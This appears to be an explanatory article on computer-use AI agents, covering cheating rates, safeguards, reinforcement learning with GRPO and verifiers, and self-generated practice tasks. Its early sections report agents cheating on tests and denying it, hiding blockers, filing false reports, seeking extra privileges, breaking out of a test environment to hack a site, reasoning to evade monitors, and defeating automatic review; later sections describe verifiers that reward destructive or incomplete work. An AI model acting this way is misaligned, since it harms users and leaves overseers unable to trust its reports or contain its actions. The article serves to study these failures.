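|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The test has only 25 scenarios, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the difference between 1% and 50% is far too large to be chance. It covers agents in general, not only those that use a screen.

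The main reason to care about minor cheating is in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports this concern. InternetUA cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

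OpenAI then built a test based on that incident. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

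False reports make every other failure worse, because the user has no reason to look for damage. Sediqin and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 5 sometimes makes them. Asking the agent directly may not help. When the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

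Newer models are more honest on some measures. Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra made misleading claims about its own abilities 4.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests of "blocker deception", or failing to mention an obstacle that blocked the work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced this deception.

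### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before it buys, sends, deletes or publishes anything. This works well when such actions are rare. If an agent asks 50 times a day, the user has to keep coming back to the computer and may start approving requests without reading them. The user also needs to see the actual order or message, because an agent that has misread the page will describe it wrongly when it asks for approval.

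Limited permissions reduce the harm an agent can do even if nobody is watching. An agent that can read email but not send it can't email private messages to an attacker. A payment card with a $100 limit caps the loss from a bad purchase. But each restriction rules out some legitimate work, and the agent may stop halfway through a task when it reaches one. The system itself has to enforce the limits, since agents in OSWorld 2.0 sometimes tried to gain extra privileges when they got stuck.

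With automatic review, a second model or program checks each action, so the user is interrupted less often. Claude Code has used such a check by default since mid-August in place of most permission prompts, but Rehberger's attack defeated this setting. In OpenAI's benchmark, automatic review prevented about 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's, probably because a careful model avoids the obvious mistakes and the ones it still makes are harder for a reviewer to recognise.

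OpenAI warns that its extra automatic checks for Astra can also slow, pause or stop permitted tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. Some of the checks use the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring.

A separate account or virtual machine protects the user's own files and passwords. If the agent fills the disk or deletes a folder, the user can restore a snapshot. This setup takes time and is less convenient, because the agent doesn't have the user's files or logins. Each login the user adds makes the agent more useful but weakens the separation. A separate machine also can't recall an email or cancel a bank transfer.

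### An example with a thousand purchases

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 purchases. It completes 950 correctly, stops before paying in 40 cases and orders the wrong item in ten. Its success rate is 95%, and its rate of harmful errors is 1%. Assume that either a person or an automatic reviewer would catch eight of the ten wrong orders. The person needs 30 seconds to check an order, and the automatic reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of good orders. These numbers are invented, though the 80% catch rate matches what automatic review achieved for GPT-5.6 Sol.

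| Safeguard | Wrong orders that go through | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None |
| A person approves every order | 2 | 960 interruptions, 8 hours of checking |
| A person approves the most expensive tenth | About 9 | 96 interruptions, 48 minutes of checking |
| Automatic review | 2 | About 10 good orders blocked |

Having a person approve every order takes an hour of work for each wrong order it prevents. That is worthwhile for plane tickets but not for printer paper. Checking only the expensive orders prevents few errors but protects against the largest losses.

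Two errors in 1,000 may be acceptable for purchases that the user can return, but even one may be too many for payments that nobody can reverse. If errors are independent, an agent with a harmful error rate of one in 1,000 has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 payments. To have a 95% chance of making none, it would need a rate of about one in 19,500. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take more than 58,000 test payments with no harmful errors, whereas OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks.

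## How does reinforcement learning train these agents?

Computer-use agents normally learn first by imitating recorded sessions, then by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Reinforcement learning has improved weaker models much more than the strongest openly documented system of late 2026, which gained only about three to four points because imitation had already given it most of its ability.

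### What imitation leaves out

Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the next action in a recorded session from the screenshots and actions before it. The recordings come from people or stronger models.

Suppose a person records herself changing a delivery address. She opens the account menu, clicks "Addresses", edits the street and saves. She never opens the wrong menu, so the recording doesn't show how to get out of one. An agent trained on such recordings will sometimes open the wrong menu, and because it hasn't practised on anything like the resulting screen, its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning in *ARPO* because, they say, agents trained only by imitation can't correct themselves, so their errors accumulate.

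Imitation has other limits. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that human recordings of complex tasks are very expensive, and that a model that copies a stronger model is limited by what the stronger model can do.

Developers can deliberately include mistakes in training recordings. For its agent UI-TARS-2, ByteDance recorded experts demonstrating complex tasks and novices working through unfamiliar ones by trial and error, according to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). Both groups spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. Such recordings show a model how people recover from their own mistakes, but the model may make different ones.

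An agent that learns from its own rollouts practises in the situations its mistakes create. It also learns from failed attempts, which imitation usually discards, because reinforcement learning makes the actions in them less likely.

Agents still have to learn by imitation first, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on an agent from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, used recordings of people using engineering software and the 3D program Blender, which an agent is unlikely to learn to use by trial and error.

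### One training cycle

A typical cycle runs as follows:

1. **Reset.** The training system starts several virtual machines from the same saved state, with the same files, request and step budget.
2. **Attempt.** The current policy makes one rollout on each machine. The rollouts differ because the model's output is partly random.
3. **Verify.** A verifier inspects each machine and assigns a reward.
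4. **Update.** The training procedure adjusts the model, and the new version makes the next rollouts.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on a family of agents released in November by a Shanghai company, gives a real example in which the agent had to switch the email program Thunderbird to its "Tags" view, hide the "Get Messages" button and close the program. Two rollouts in a group of eight began with the same five actions. In one, the agent then hid the entire header that contained the button, while in the other it opened the header's menu and hid only the button. The agent reported success in both, but the verifier checked Thunderbird's saved settings and gave the first a 0 and the second a 1. Five of the eight rollouts succeeded.

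### How GRPO compares attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for mathematical reasoning, is the most common way to turn these rewards into an update. It gives each rollout an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the rollout's reward, μ is the mean reward of its group and σ is the group's standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

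- Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The advantages add up to zero, so the two successes together weigh as much as the six failures. Each success counts for more when successes are rare. In the Thunderbird group, where five of eight succeeded, each success had an advantage of only about +0.77, and each failure about −1.29.

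The update raises the probability of the tokens the model produced in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A limit keeps any one update from changing the model too much. With the settings Lu and colleagues used, tokens in successful rollouts stop contributing to the update once their probability has risen by 30%, and tokens in failed rollouts stop once theirs has fallen by 20%.

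GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including tokens behind actions that didn't affect the result. A failed rollout may contain 40 good steps and one bad one, and GRPO makes all 41 less likely. If the successful rollouts contain the same good steps, the effects on those steps largely cancel, and training mainly changes the steps that differ between rollouts. The effects cancel less well on long tasks, where the rollouts may have little in common.

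An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict the eventual reward from each point in the rollout. In principle, these predictions can show where an attempt went wrong. ByteDance used a modified version of PPO for UI-TARS-2 and trained the predicting model in advance. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of these predictions, so it doesn't need a second model.

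### Groups that give no signal

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, even though running it took eight virtual machines.

If each of G rollouts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all succeed is p^G and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G. These can't both happen, so the chance of a group with no signal is

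p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a hard task with p = 0.02 and G = 8, this is 0.02⁸ + 0.98⁸, or about 85%.

| Chance of success per rollout | No signal, 8 rollouts | No signal, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

Larger groups help, but even with 64 rollouts, a group on the 2% task would give no signal about 27% of the time. The agent therefore learns most efficiently from tasks it completes about half the time.

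### Slow environments

A computer-use agent has to wait for programs to open and pages to load after almost every action, whereas a mathematics model can write out hundreds of attempts at a problem without waiting. Researchers therefore run many machines in parallel. Lu and colleagues used 256 virtual machines in May 2025. A few months later, Lai and colleagues and ByteDance each had several thousand. Qwen-CUA had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors, enough to run tens of thousands of environments at once.

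If the system waits for every rollout to finish before it updates the model, one 100-step rollout can leave hundreds of machines idle, and adding more machines doesn't fix this. Many systems therefore train asynchronously, updating the model while unfinished rollouts continue. A single rollout may then contain actions from two versions of the model, as happened in the Thunderbird group. The training system has to record which version produced each action, and the update becomes an approximation.

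Screenshots slow down training. Putting all of a rollout's screenshots in one training example makes it very long, but using a separate example for each step produces far too many examples. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cuts each rollout into segments that keep only the most recent screenshots, along with a text record of earlier steps. This reduced the time per training update from 750 seconds to 265.

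The number of recent screenshots also affected what the agent could do. In one task, it had to save every open blog article as a PDF named after its title. With five screenshots, it succeeded in seven of eight rollouts. With one, it did not retain the naming rule and always failed. With eight or more, it got stuck repeating actions and also always failed. Across all of OSWorld, however, the number of screenshots changed the score by only two or three points.

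Most live websites can't serve as training environments because they require logins, limit traffic and can't be reset. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build 94 imitation web applications. A training system can load any starting state into them and keep parallel rollouts from affecting one another. The imitations leave out real login procedures, network delays and rare server failures, so agents get no practice with these.

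### Rare rewards

The most common way to deal with rare rewards is to avoid tasks that are too hard. Lu and colleagues tried each OSWorld task 16 times with their starting model and kept 128 tasks on which it succeeded at least once. Qwen-CUA's developers ran each task eight times and kept only tasks with at least one success and at least one failure.

A model's abilities change during training, so a selection of training tasks made at the start goes out of date. Lv and colleagues keep a running estimate of the agent's success rate on each task and choose tasks near 50% most often. A task with a 10% success rate gets about 28% as much weight as one at 50%. They choose one fifth of each batch without using these weights, so the agent still occasionally sees other tasks. Without this method, their agent scored 63.7% on OSWorld instead of 68.7%.

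Selecting tasks saves computing power but doesn't teach the agent to do the hardest ones. Qwen-CUA runs eight trials of each task and drops the task if the agent fails them all, so a task with a 2% success rate has an 85% chance of being dropped.

Lu and colleagues' system, ARPO, instead stores successful rollouts. When all eight new attempts at a task fail, it replaces one with a stored success. The group then has one reward of 1 and seven of 0, a difference the agent can learn from. Their agent scored 26.0% on OSWorld with GRPO alone and 29.9% with stored successes. The method needs at least one success to begin with, and a stored rollout may no longer resemble what the current model would do.

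Another approach is to split the task into stages. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes saving the whole virtual machine whenever an attempt reaches a verified milestone, so that later attempts can start from there. Suppose a task has three stages and the agent completes each 27% of the time. It would complete the whole task about 2% of the time, so it would need around 50 attempts on average to succeed once. With saved milestones, it would need about 11 attempts, each at a single stage. NorthCUA trains the agent to imitate the resulting successes before reinforcement learning begins.

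A verifier can also reward partial progress. CUA-Gym and Qwen-CUA allow rewards between 0 and 1, so eight failed attempts can still earn different rewards depending on how much each got right. Other systems estimate progress during the attempt. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) cites one, ProgRM, which predicts after every step how close the agent is to finishing. These methods give more frequent feedback, but they can also reward an agent for work that is nearly right but still unusable.

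### Three kinds of verifier

A verifier's mistakes affect what the agent learns. If the verifier accepts bad work, training makes the agent more likely to produce bad work.

| Verifier | What it inspects | Cost of a new task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test written by a person | Files, settings, database records | Hours of expert work | Too few tasks |
| Script written by a model | Files, settings, database records | Computing time | May check the wrong thing |
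| Vision-language model as judge | Usually the final screenshot | Almost none | Can't see hidden state and is easier to fool |

People who write tests can consider what the user wanted, but writing them takes time. Each OSWorld task took about five hours to create, and a reinforcement learning run may need thousands of tasks.

A language model can write the scripts much faster. But a model that both solves a task and writes its check tends to test whether an agent followed the same procedure rather than whether it achieved the goal. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the work between two AI agents. One builds the starting state and a correctly finished state. The other sees the task and both states, but not the scripts that built them, and writes the check. The agents keep revising until the check can distinguish the two states. Other models then vote on the quality of each task, and a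 strong agent attempts it to confirm that it is possible. This process produced 32,112 tasks across 110 applications.

Scripts written this way still make mistakes. Lv and colleagues use a similar process, and their scripts agreed with an expert on 82.5% of the rollouts the expert reviewed, ten per application. The agent trained with rewards from these scripts still improved greatly, so training can tolerate a good deal of error, but nobody has measured how much better the agent would have done with perfect checks.

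Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their rewards depend only on the final state, so a destructive series of actions earns the same reward as a clean edit with the same result. An agent that deletes a customer's address book and retypes it correctly would earn full reward. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) argues more broadly that training teaches agents little about recognising risk because it rewards them mainly for finishing tasks.

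A vision-language model, which can interpret images, can use the request and the final screenshot to judge whether the task is complete, without a script. This works for any application, but a screenshot may not show whether a file was saved or in what format.

False positives do the most damage when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its rollouts, and the judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 100 rollouts, the judge passes nine successes and nine failures. Half of the rollouts that training reinforces are then failures, even though the judge is 90% accurate.

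Judges can do better if they investigate. NorthCUA's evaluator uses tools to inspect the machine after the agent stops, but NorthCUA uses it mainly to select demonstrations and relies on scripts for reinforcement learning. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains verifiers to check results proactively.

### Correcting a noisy judge

If a judge's error rates are known, a formula can correct its average reward. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, had a small open model judge final screenshots. They measured its error rates on a separate set of tasks with correct labels, then used

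corrected reward = (v − f) / (1 − f − m)

where v is the judge's verdict (1 or 0), f is the share of failures that it wrongly passes, and m is the share of successes that it wrongly fails. The formula requires f + m to be less than 1, meaning that the judge does better than guessing.

Suppose 10% of true failures pass (f) and 20% of true successes fail (m). A pass then earns a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29, and a fail earns −0.1 / 0.7 ≈ −0.14. A true success passes 80% of the time and fails 20% of the time, so its average reward is exactly 1, while the average for a true failure is 0.

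Sumyk and Kosovan trained agents on three operating systems. With corrected rewards and a separate model for each system, the success rate rose from 28.3% to 43.2% on OSWorld, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows Agent Arena and from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOSWorld. The average gain was 12.6 points, 5.1 points more than with the judge's uncorrected verdicts.

However, the correction can't identify which verdicts were wrong. It gives every pass one fixed value and every fail another. Under GRPO, raw and corrected rewards would produce identical advantages within a group, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes any fixed shift or change of scale. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, where the size of the rewards can affect training, so their gain doesn't show that the correction would help most current systems.

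The error rates may also change during training. An agent that finds a way to make unfinished work look finished will do it more often, which raises f above the value measured at the start. A fixed correction would then be too weak.

### From DigiRL to UI-TARS-2

Lv and colleagues trace this line of work to DigiRL, which in 2024 trained agents by live reinforcement learning on Android devices. Later that year, WebRL applied the approach to websites and adjusted the training tasks as the agent improved.

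ARPO, a method from Lu and colleagues, was an early attempt to use reinforcement learning on a full desktop. It raised the OSWorld score of UI-TARS-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 23.5% to 29.9% with a limit of 15 steps per task. But its 128 training tasks came from OSWorld, so the agent had practised on about a third of the test. The agent improved a lot on the kinds of tasks used in training but hardly at all on others.

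ComputerRL, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, reached 48.1% in August 2025 with a 9-billion-parameter model. Lai and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with a 64% relative gain, which implies a score of about 29% beforehand. Their agent could call purpose-built programming interfaces as well as click, so the score reflects more than screen skills. A 2026 version of the paper reports 48.9%.

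Lai and colleagues also had to deal with entropy collapse, in which a model settles on a few behaviors as training continues and its rollouts become too similar to learn from. Their remedy, Entropulse, periodically pauses reinforcement learning and trains the model to imitate a varied set of its own successful rollouts. This restores some of the variety, and the scores start rising again.

UI-TARS-2, from September 2025, combined reinforcement learning with a continuous supply of new data. After each round, the best rollouts became demonstrations for the agent to imitate, and the weaker ones went into an earlier, broader stage of training. The agent scored 47.5% on OSWorld, 50.6% on Windows Agent Arena and 73.3% on AndroidWorld. On 15 browser games, it averaged about 60% of human performance.

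### The strongest systems of 2026

The next table compares scores on OSWorld or OSWorld-Verified before and after training. Step limits differ, so the changes are more informative than the final scores.

| System | Date | Before | After | Training between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPO | May 2025 | 23.5% | 29.9% | Reinforcement learning |
| ComputerRL | August 2025 | about 29% | 48.1% | Reinforcement learning |
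| CUA-Gym, smaller model | May 2026 | about 53% | 62.1% | Reinforcement learning |
| CUA-Gym, larger model | May 2026 | 62.2% | 72.6% | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
| ScaleCUA, 9B | July 2026 | 41.8% | 68.7% | Whole training process |
| NorthCUA-Pro | November 2026 | 85.9% | 88.6% | Reinforcement learning |

NorthCUA shows most clearly what each training stage adds. Training NorthCUA-Pro to imitate long, verified workflows raised its OSWorld-Verified score from 75.8% to 85.9% and its strict completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 from 9.3% to 27.3%. Reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks then raised these to 88.6% and 30.6%, though the gain on OSWorld 2.0 amounts to three or four tasks. For the mid-sized model, reinforcement learning raised the partial score from 46.3% to 50.1% but left strict completion at 18.5%.

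Qwen-CUA's score on held-out tasks similarly rose from 73.4% to a peak of 77.0% during its final round of reinforcement learning, then slipped slightly.

Verifiers may matter more than these small gains suggest. NorthCUA selected its long demonstrations by checking which attempts had succeeded, so verified outcomes shaped the imitation stage too. A model that already scores 86% also has less room to improve.

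Gains tend to shrink on unfamiliar software. Compared with the original models, CUA-Gym's two trained models scored 7.6 and 10.4 points higher on OSWorld-Verified, but only 3.7 and 2.0 points higher on WebArena, a set of websites absent from the training. Qwen-CUA was trained to use only a mouse and keyboard. When it also had a command line on a test of personal computer tasks, it needed fewer turns, but its score fell from 58.7% to 55.1%.

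Training on more tasks seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, and the largest set gave the best results, with no sign of levelling off. They also argue for training on a wider variety of applications. In their test, which used imitation learning, going from 10 to 80 applications with the same amount of data helped modestly, while doubling the data helped considerably more.

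Reinforcement learning can also produce behavior that nobody designed. The CUA-Gym agent began with one action per turn and learned to send several together when it could predict the result, such as opening a menu and choosing "Export". Its rollouts became 33% to 45% shorter, probably because of the step limit, since attempts that finished in time received higher rewards than attempts that ran out of steps.

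The best open systems now match leading commercial models on short tasks and come close on long ones.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, strict | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Pro | 88.6% | 30.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 87.6% | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| NorthCUA-Nano (9B) | 78.9% | 13.0% | 45.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
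| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 41.7% (modified test) | 77.9% (modified test) |

NorthCUA's developers ran their own tests, and the conditions differ between models. NorthCUA-Nano scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a leading commercial model in June, despite having only 9 billion parameters. NorthCUA-Pro is level with Claude Opus 5 but well behind Claude Fable 5.1, whose score comes from a modified test. On WebArena-Verified, NorthCUA-Pro completed 76.3% of single-site tasks but only 35.4% of tasks that spanned several sites.

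Open systems can still lag behind closed ones on safety. On RedTeamCUA, a test of prompt injection, 16.4% of attacks succeeded against Qwen-CUA, compared with 36.6% against its predecessor and 0.7% against Claude Opus 4.8.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

Chinese developers have published the most detail about their training. Alibaba's Qwen team has described its computing fleet, its roughly 40,000 training tasks, how it chooses among them and the formula it uses to update the model. Some of those tasks include a simulated user, as OSWorld 2.0 does. ByteDance has described its virtual machines and how data moves between training stages. NorthCUA's developers have released their models and harness code.

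OpenAI has said much less. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, it credits "big bets" on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions targeted training for professional environments. The announcement doesn't describe the practice tasks, the software the model trained on or the verifiers, and it gives no scores from before and after reinforcement learning. The comparison tables in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* list the sizes of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models as undisclosed.

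Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from practice on screens and how much from a better underlying model. Such questions can remain open even when developers publish detailed reports. Qwen-CUA's developers changed the demonstrations, teacher models and practice tasks between training rounds, and they warn against attributing their rising scores to any one of these changes.

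## How can a model set its own practice tasks?

A model can learn to set its own practice tasks if one copy, the proposer, invents tasks for another, the solver, and training rewards the proposer for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. In software with accounts and files, the best results so far come from making the proposer complete each task first and saving the outcome to check the solver's work against. The agents in these experiments worked through text and code, not screens.

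### The proposer and the solver

Most systems repeat the same cycle:

1. **Propose.** The proposer writes a task and supplies some way to check it.
2. **Filter.** A program discards tasks that are malformed or that nothing can check.
3. **Solve.** The solver attempts each remaining task several times.
4. **Score.** A verifier marks the attempts. The solver earns reward for succeeding, and the proposer earns reward for a task of the right difficulty.
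5. **Update.** Reinforcement learning adjusts both roles, and the next tasks come from the new proposer.

In some systems a single model plays both roles, so every update affects both. In others, two copies of the same model train separately.

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) says that a proposed task must be feasible, verifiable and difficult. In one of the paper's examples, the proposer asked for the return of an order that didn't exist. The solver fails such a task whatever it does, so it learns nothing useful. "Tidy up my account" is feasible, but no program can tell whether the solver has done it. A program could verify "Open the home page", but that task is too easy to teach the solver anything.

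### Checks from running code and from agreement

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks answers by running code. Suppose the proposer writes a short Python program that sorts a list and returns the second item, and supplies the list 7, 3, 5. Python runs the program and gets 5. The solver sees the program and the list and has to predict the output. In other tasks, the solver has to find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples.

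Python runs the program to get the right answer, so the proposer doesn't have to supply it. If the program crashes, the system throws the task away. The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that the reward is 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail.

The method used no human-written tasks, yet it raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a coding model of the same size. The best version scored 1.8 points higher across coding and mathematics than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples.

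R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no outside source of answers, so its solver answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls this approach "ungrounded", in contrast to Absolute Zero's use of Python. The approach can handle questions that no program can check, but if most attempts share a mistake, training reinforces it. R-Zero also keeps only questions whose solve rate falls within a fixed band. As *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) points out, the solver has to make extra attempts at every candidate question to measure that rate.

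Neither kind of check is easy to apply to software whose state changes as the agent uses it. A Python program contains everything needed to work out its result, but whether an agent can return last week's order depends on what is in the account, which an earlier action may have changed.

Agreement between attempts is harder to use as a reward because two successful sessions may share few actions. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) makes this point about robots, where there is no simple test of whether two sequences of movements are equivalent and every attempt is expensive. With software, a system can at least compare the final states. But if most attempts fail without changing anything, the most common final state is the starting state, and the solver would be rewarded for doing nothing.

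### Self-Challenging Agents

Zhou and colleagues let the proposer use the software before it writes a task. In a simulated shop, it can look up customers and orders to find out what is possible. It then writes an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution, and three wrong solutions. The system keeps the task only if the example solution passes the check and all three wrong ones fail.

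Few proposed tasks meet all the requirements. With Llama 3.1 8B as the proposer, 47.7% of tasks passed when the check only had to run. This fell to 9.5% when the example solution also had to pass the check, and to 5.2% when the wrong solutions also had to fail it.

The wrong solutions were essential. Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks, but it also favoured checks that were too lenient, since a check that accepts everything also accepts the example. Some of these checks passed an agent that had done nothing. One of the researchers inspected 50 attempts for each version of the method and found none that had been rewarded by mistake once the wrong solutions were included. Many attempts still failed unfairly, mostly because the instruction left something out. For example, a task might ask for "one of my latest orders" when the check accepts only one particular order.

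After training on 800 tasks it had set itself, Llama 3.1 8B completed 23.5% of the test tasks across four tool-use environments, up from 12.0%. An earlier method, in which the model proposed tasks from its first view of the environment and judged its own success, reached 12.9%.

The number of different tasks mattered a good deal. In one environment, extra attempts at the same 200 tasks raised the success rate on those tasks but slightly lowered it on the test. With 800 tasks, extra attempts raised both success rates.

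Because the proposer doesn't learn in this method, it keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, and its tasks don't get harder as the solver improves.

### How Explorer-Zero makes a task

Explorer-Zero, published in October 2026, trains the proposer as well and doesn't require it to write a checking program. The proposer starts without a task and explores the environment. When it finds something worth doing, it declares a task and carries it out. Whenever it completes a meaningful part, it can record a subtask, and the system saves the state of the environment. At the end, the proposer writes the final instruction and the system saves the final state.

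The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the instruction. It succeeds if its changes to the environment match the proposer's. Some subtasks only involve looking something up, so they leave no change to compare. For these, the system saves the proposer's request and the value it returned, and the solver must obtain the same value.

This procedure meets two of the three requirements. The task is achievable because the proposer has just done it, and the result can be checked against the saved state. A rule-based filter then rejects tasks that repeat subtasks or whose instructions mention apps or objects the proposer never used. The share of tasks that passed the filter rose from about 45% early in training to about 80% later.

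The checks can still go wrong. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, the system compares only apps that the instruction mentions and that the proposer changed, so a solver that deletes an email while making a playlist still gets full reward. An instruction can also leave out a detail that the saved state requires, as happened with Self-Challenging Agents, and the filter doesn't test for this.

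### One task through both rewards

Liu and colleagues give an example from late in training. The proposer logged in to a simulated Spotify account, looked through the user's liked songs and playlists, created a playlist called "Evening Reflections: Melancholic Melodies" and added four songs. It recorded logging in, looking through the music and creating the playlist as three subtasks. The final instruction included the playlist's title and the names of the four songs.

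To measure difficulty, the system has the solver attempt the task eight times. If p is the share of attempts that complete the whole task, the difficulty reward is

1 − |2p − 1|

This is highest when half the attempts succeed. Absolute Zero's formula instead pays most for tasks that the solver almost never completes.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | Explorer-Zero's difficulty reward |
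|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Explorer-Zero's proposer also earns 0.3 for each subtask and 0.3 for each kind of action, which in AppWorld means each app it uses. Suppose the solver completes the playlist task in two of eight attempts:

- **Difficulty:** 1 − |2 × 0.25 − 1| = 0.5
- **Subtasks:** 3 × 0.3 = 0.9
- **Apps:** 1 × 0.3 = 0.3

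The total is 1.7. It would have been 2.2 if four attempts had succeeded and 1.2 if none had. A task of ideal difficulty with one app and no subtasks earns only 1.3, so the proposer has a strong incentive to add subtasks, whether or not they are useful.

Liu and colleagues found little sign of padding overall. With the subtask reward, a larger share of the proposer's steps contributed to the final task. But the playlist example does contain some padding. The proposer counted logging in as a subtask, against its instructions, and the filter didn't catch the error.

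The solver earns 1 for completing the task. Otherwise it earns the fraction of subtasks it reached, in any order.

| What the solver does | Reward without subtasks | Reward with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in, then stops | 0 | 0.33 |
| Logs in and looks up the same music | 0 | 0.67 |
| Does both and creates an empty playlist | 0 | 1 |
| Creates the playlist with all four songs | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows a flaw. The proposer recorded its last subtask before it added any songs, so the saved state is an empty playlist. A solver that reaches all three subtasks and then stops gets the same reward as one that completes the whole task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen whenever a failed attempt completes every subtask.

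Subtask rewards let the solver learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose two of eight attempts reach no subtask, three reach one and three reach two. Without subtask rewards, all eight earn 0. With them, the GRPO advantages are about −1.44, −0.16 and +1.12, so training favours the attempts that got furthest. In the AppWorld runs, about 22% of the solver's attempts earned no reward by the end of training, compared with 39% without subtasks.

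In each round, the proposer trains while the solver stays fixed, then the solver trains on the new proposer's tasks. Four rounds on AppWorld took roughly 29 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. By the end, the proposer was exploring for about 7 turns instead of 14 and spending more of its time carrying out its tasks.

### Explorer-Zero's results

Liu and colleagues tested the method in three environments. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text, with tasks such as cooling a plate and putting it in a cabinet. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of simple science experiments. In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code that calls apps directly.

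None of these environments has a screen, so the agent never looks at a picture, finds a button or waits for a page to load. The results show that the method can produce useful practice tasks, but they don't show that it makes an agent better at operating a graphical interface.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed. The agents had about 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and 30 billion on AppWorld.

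| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| R-Zero, adapted to compare final states | 24.28 | 24.76 | 47.32 |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.40 | 35.69 | 51.93 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

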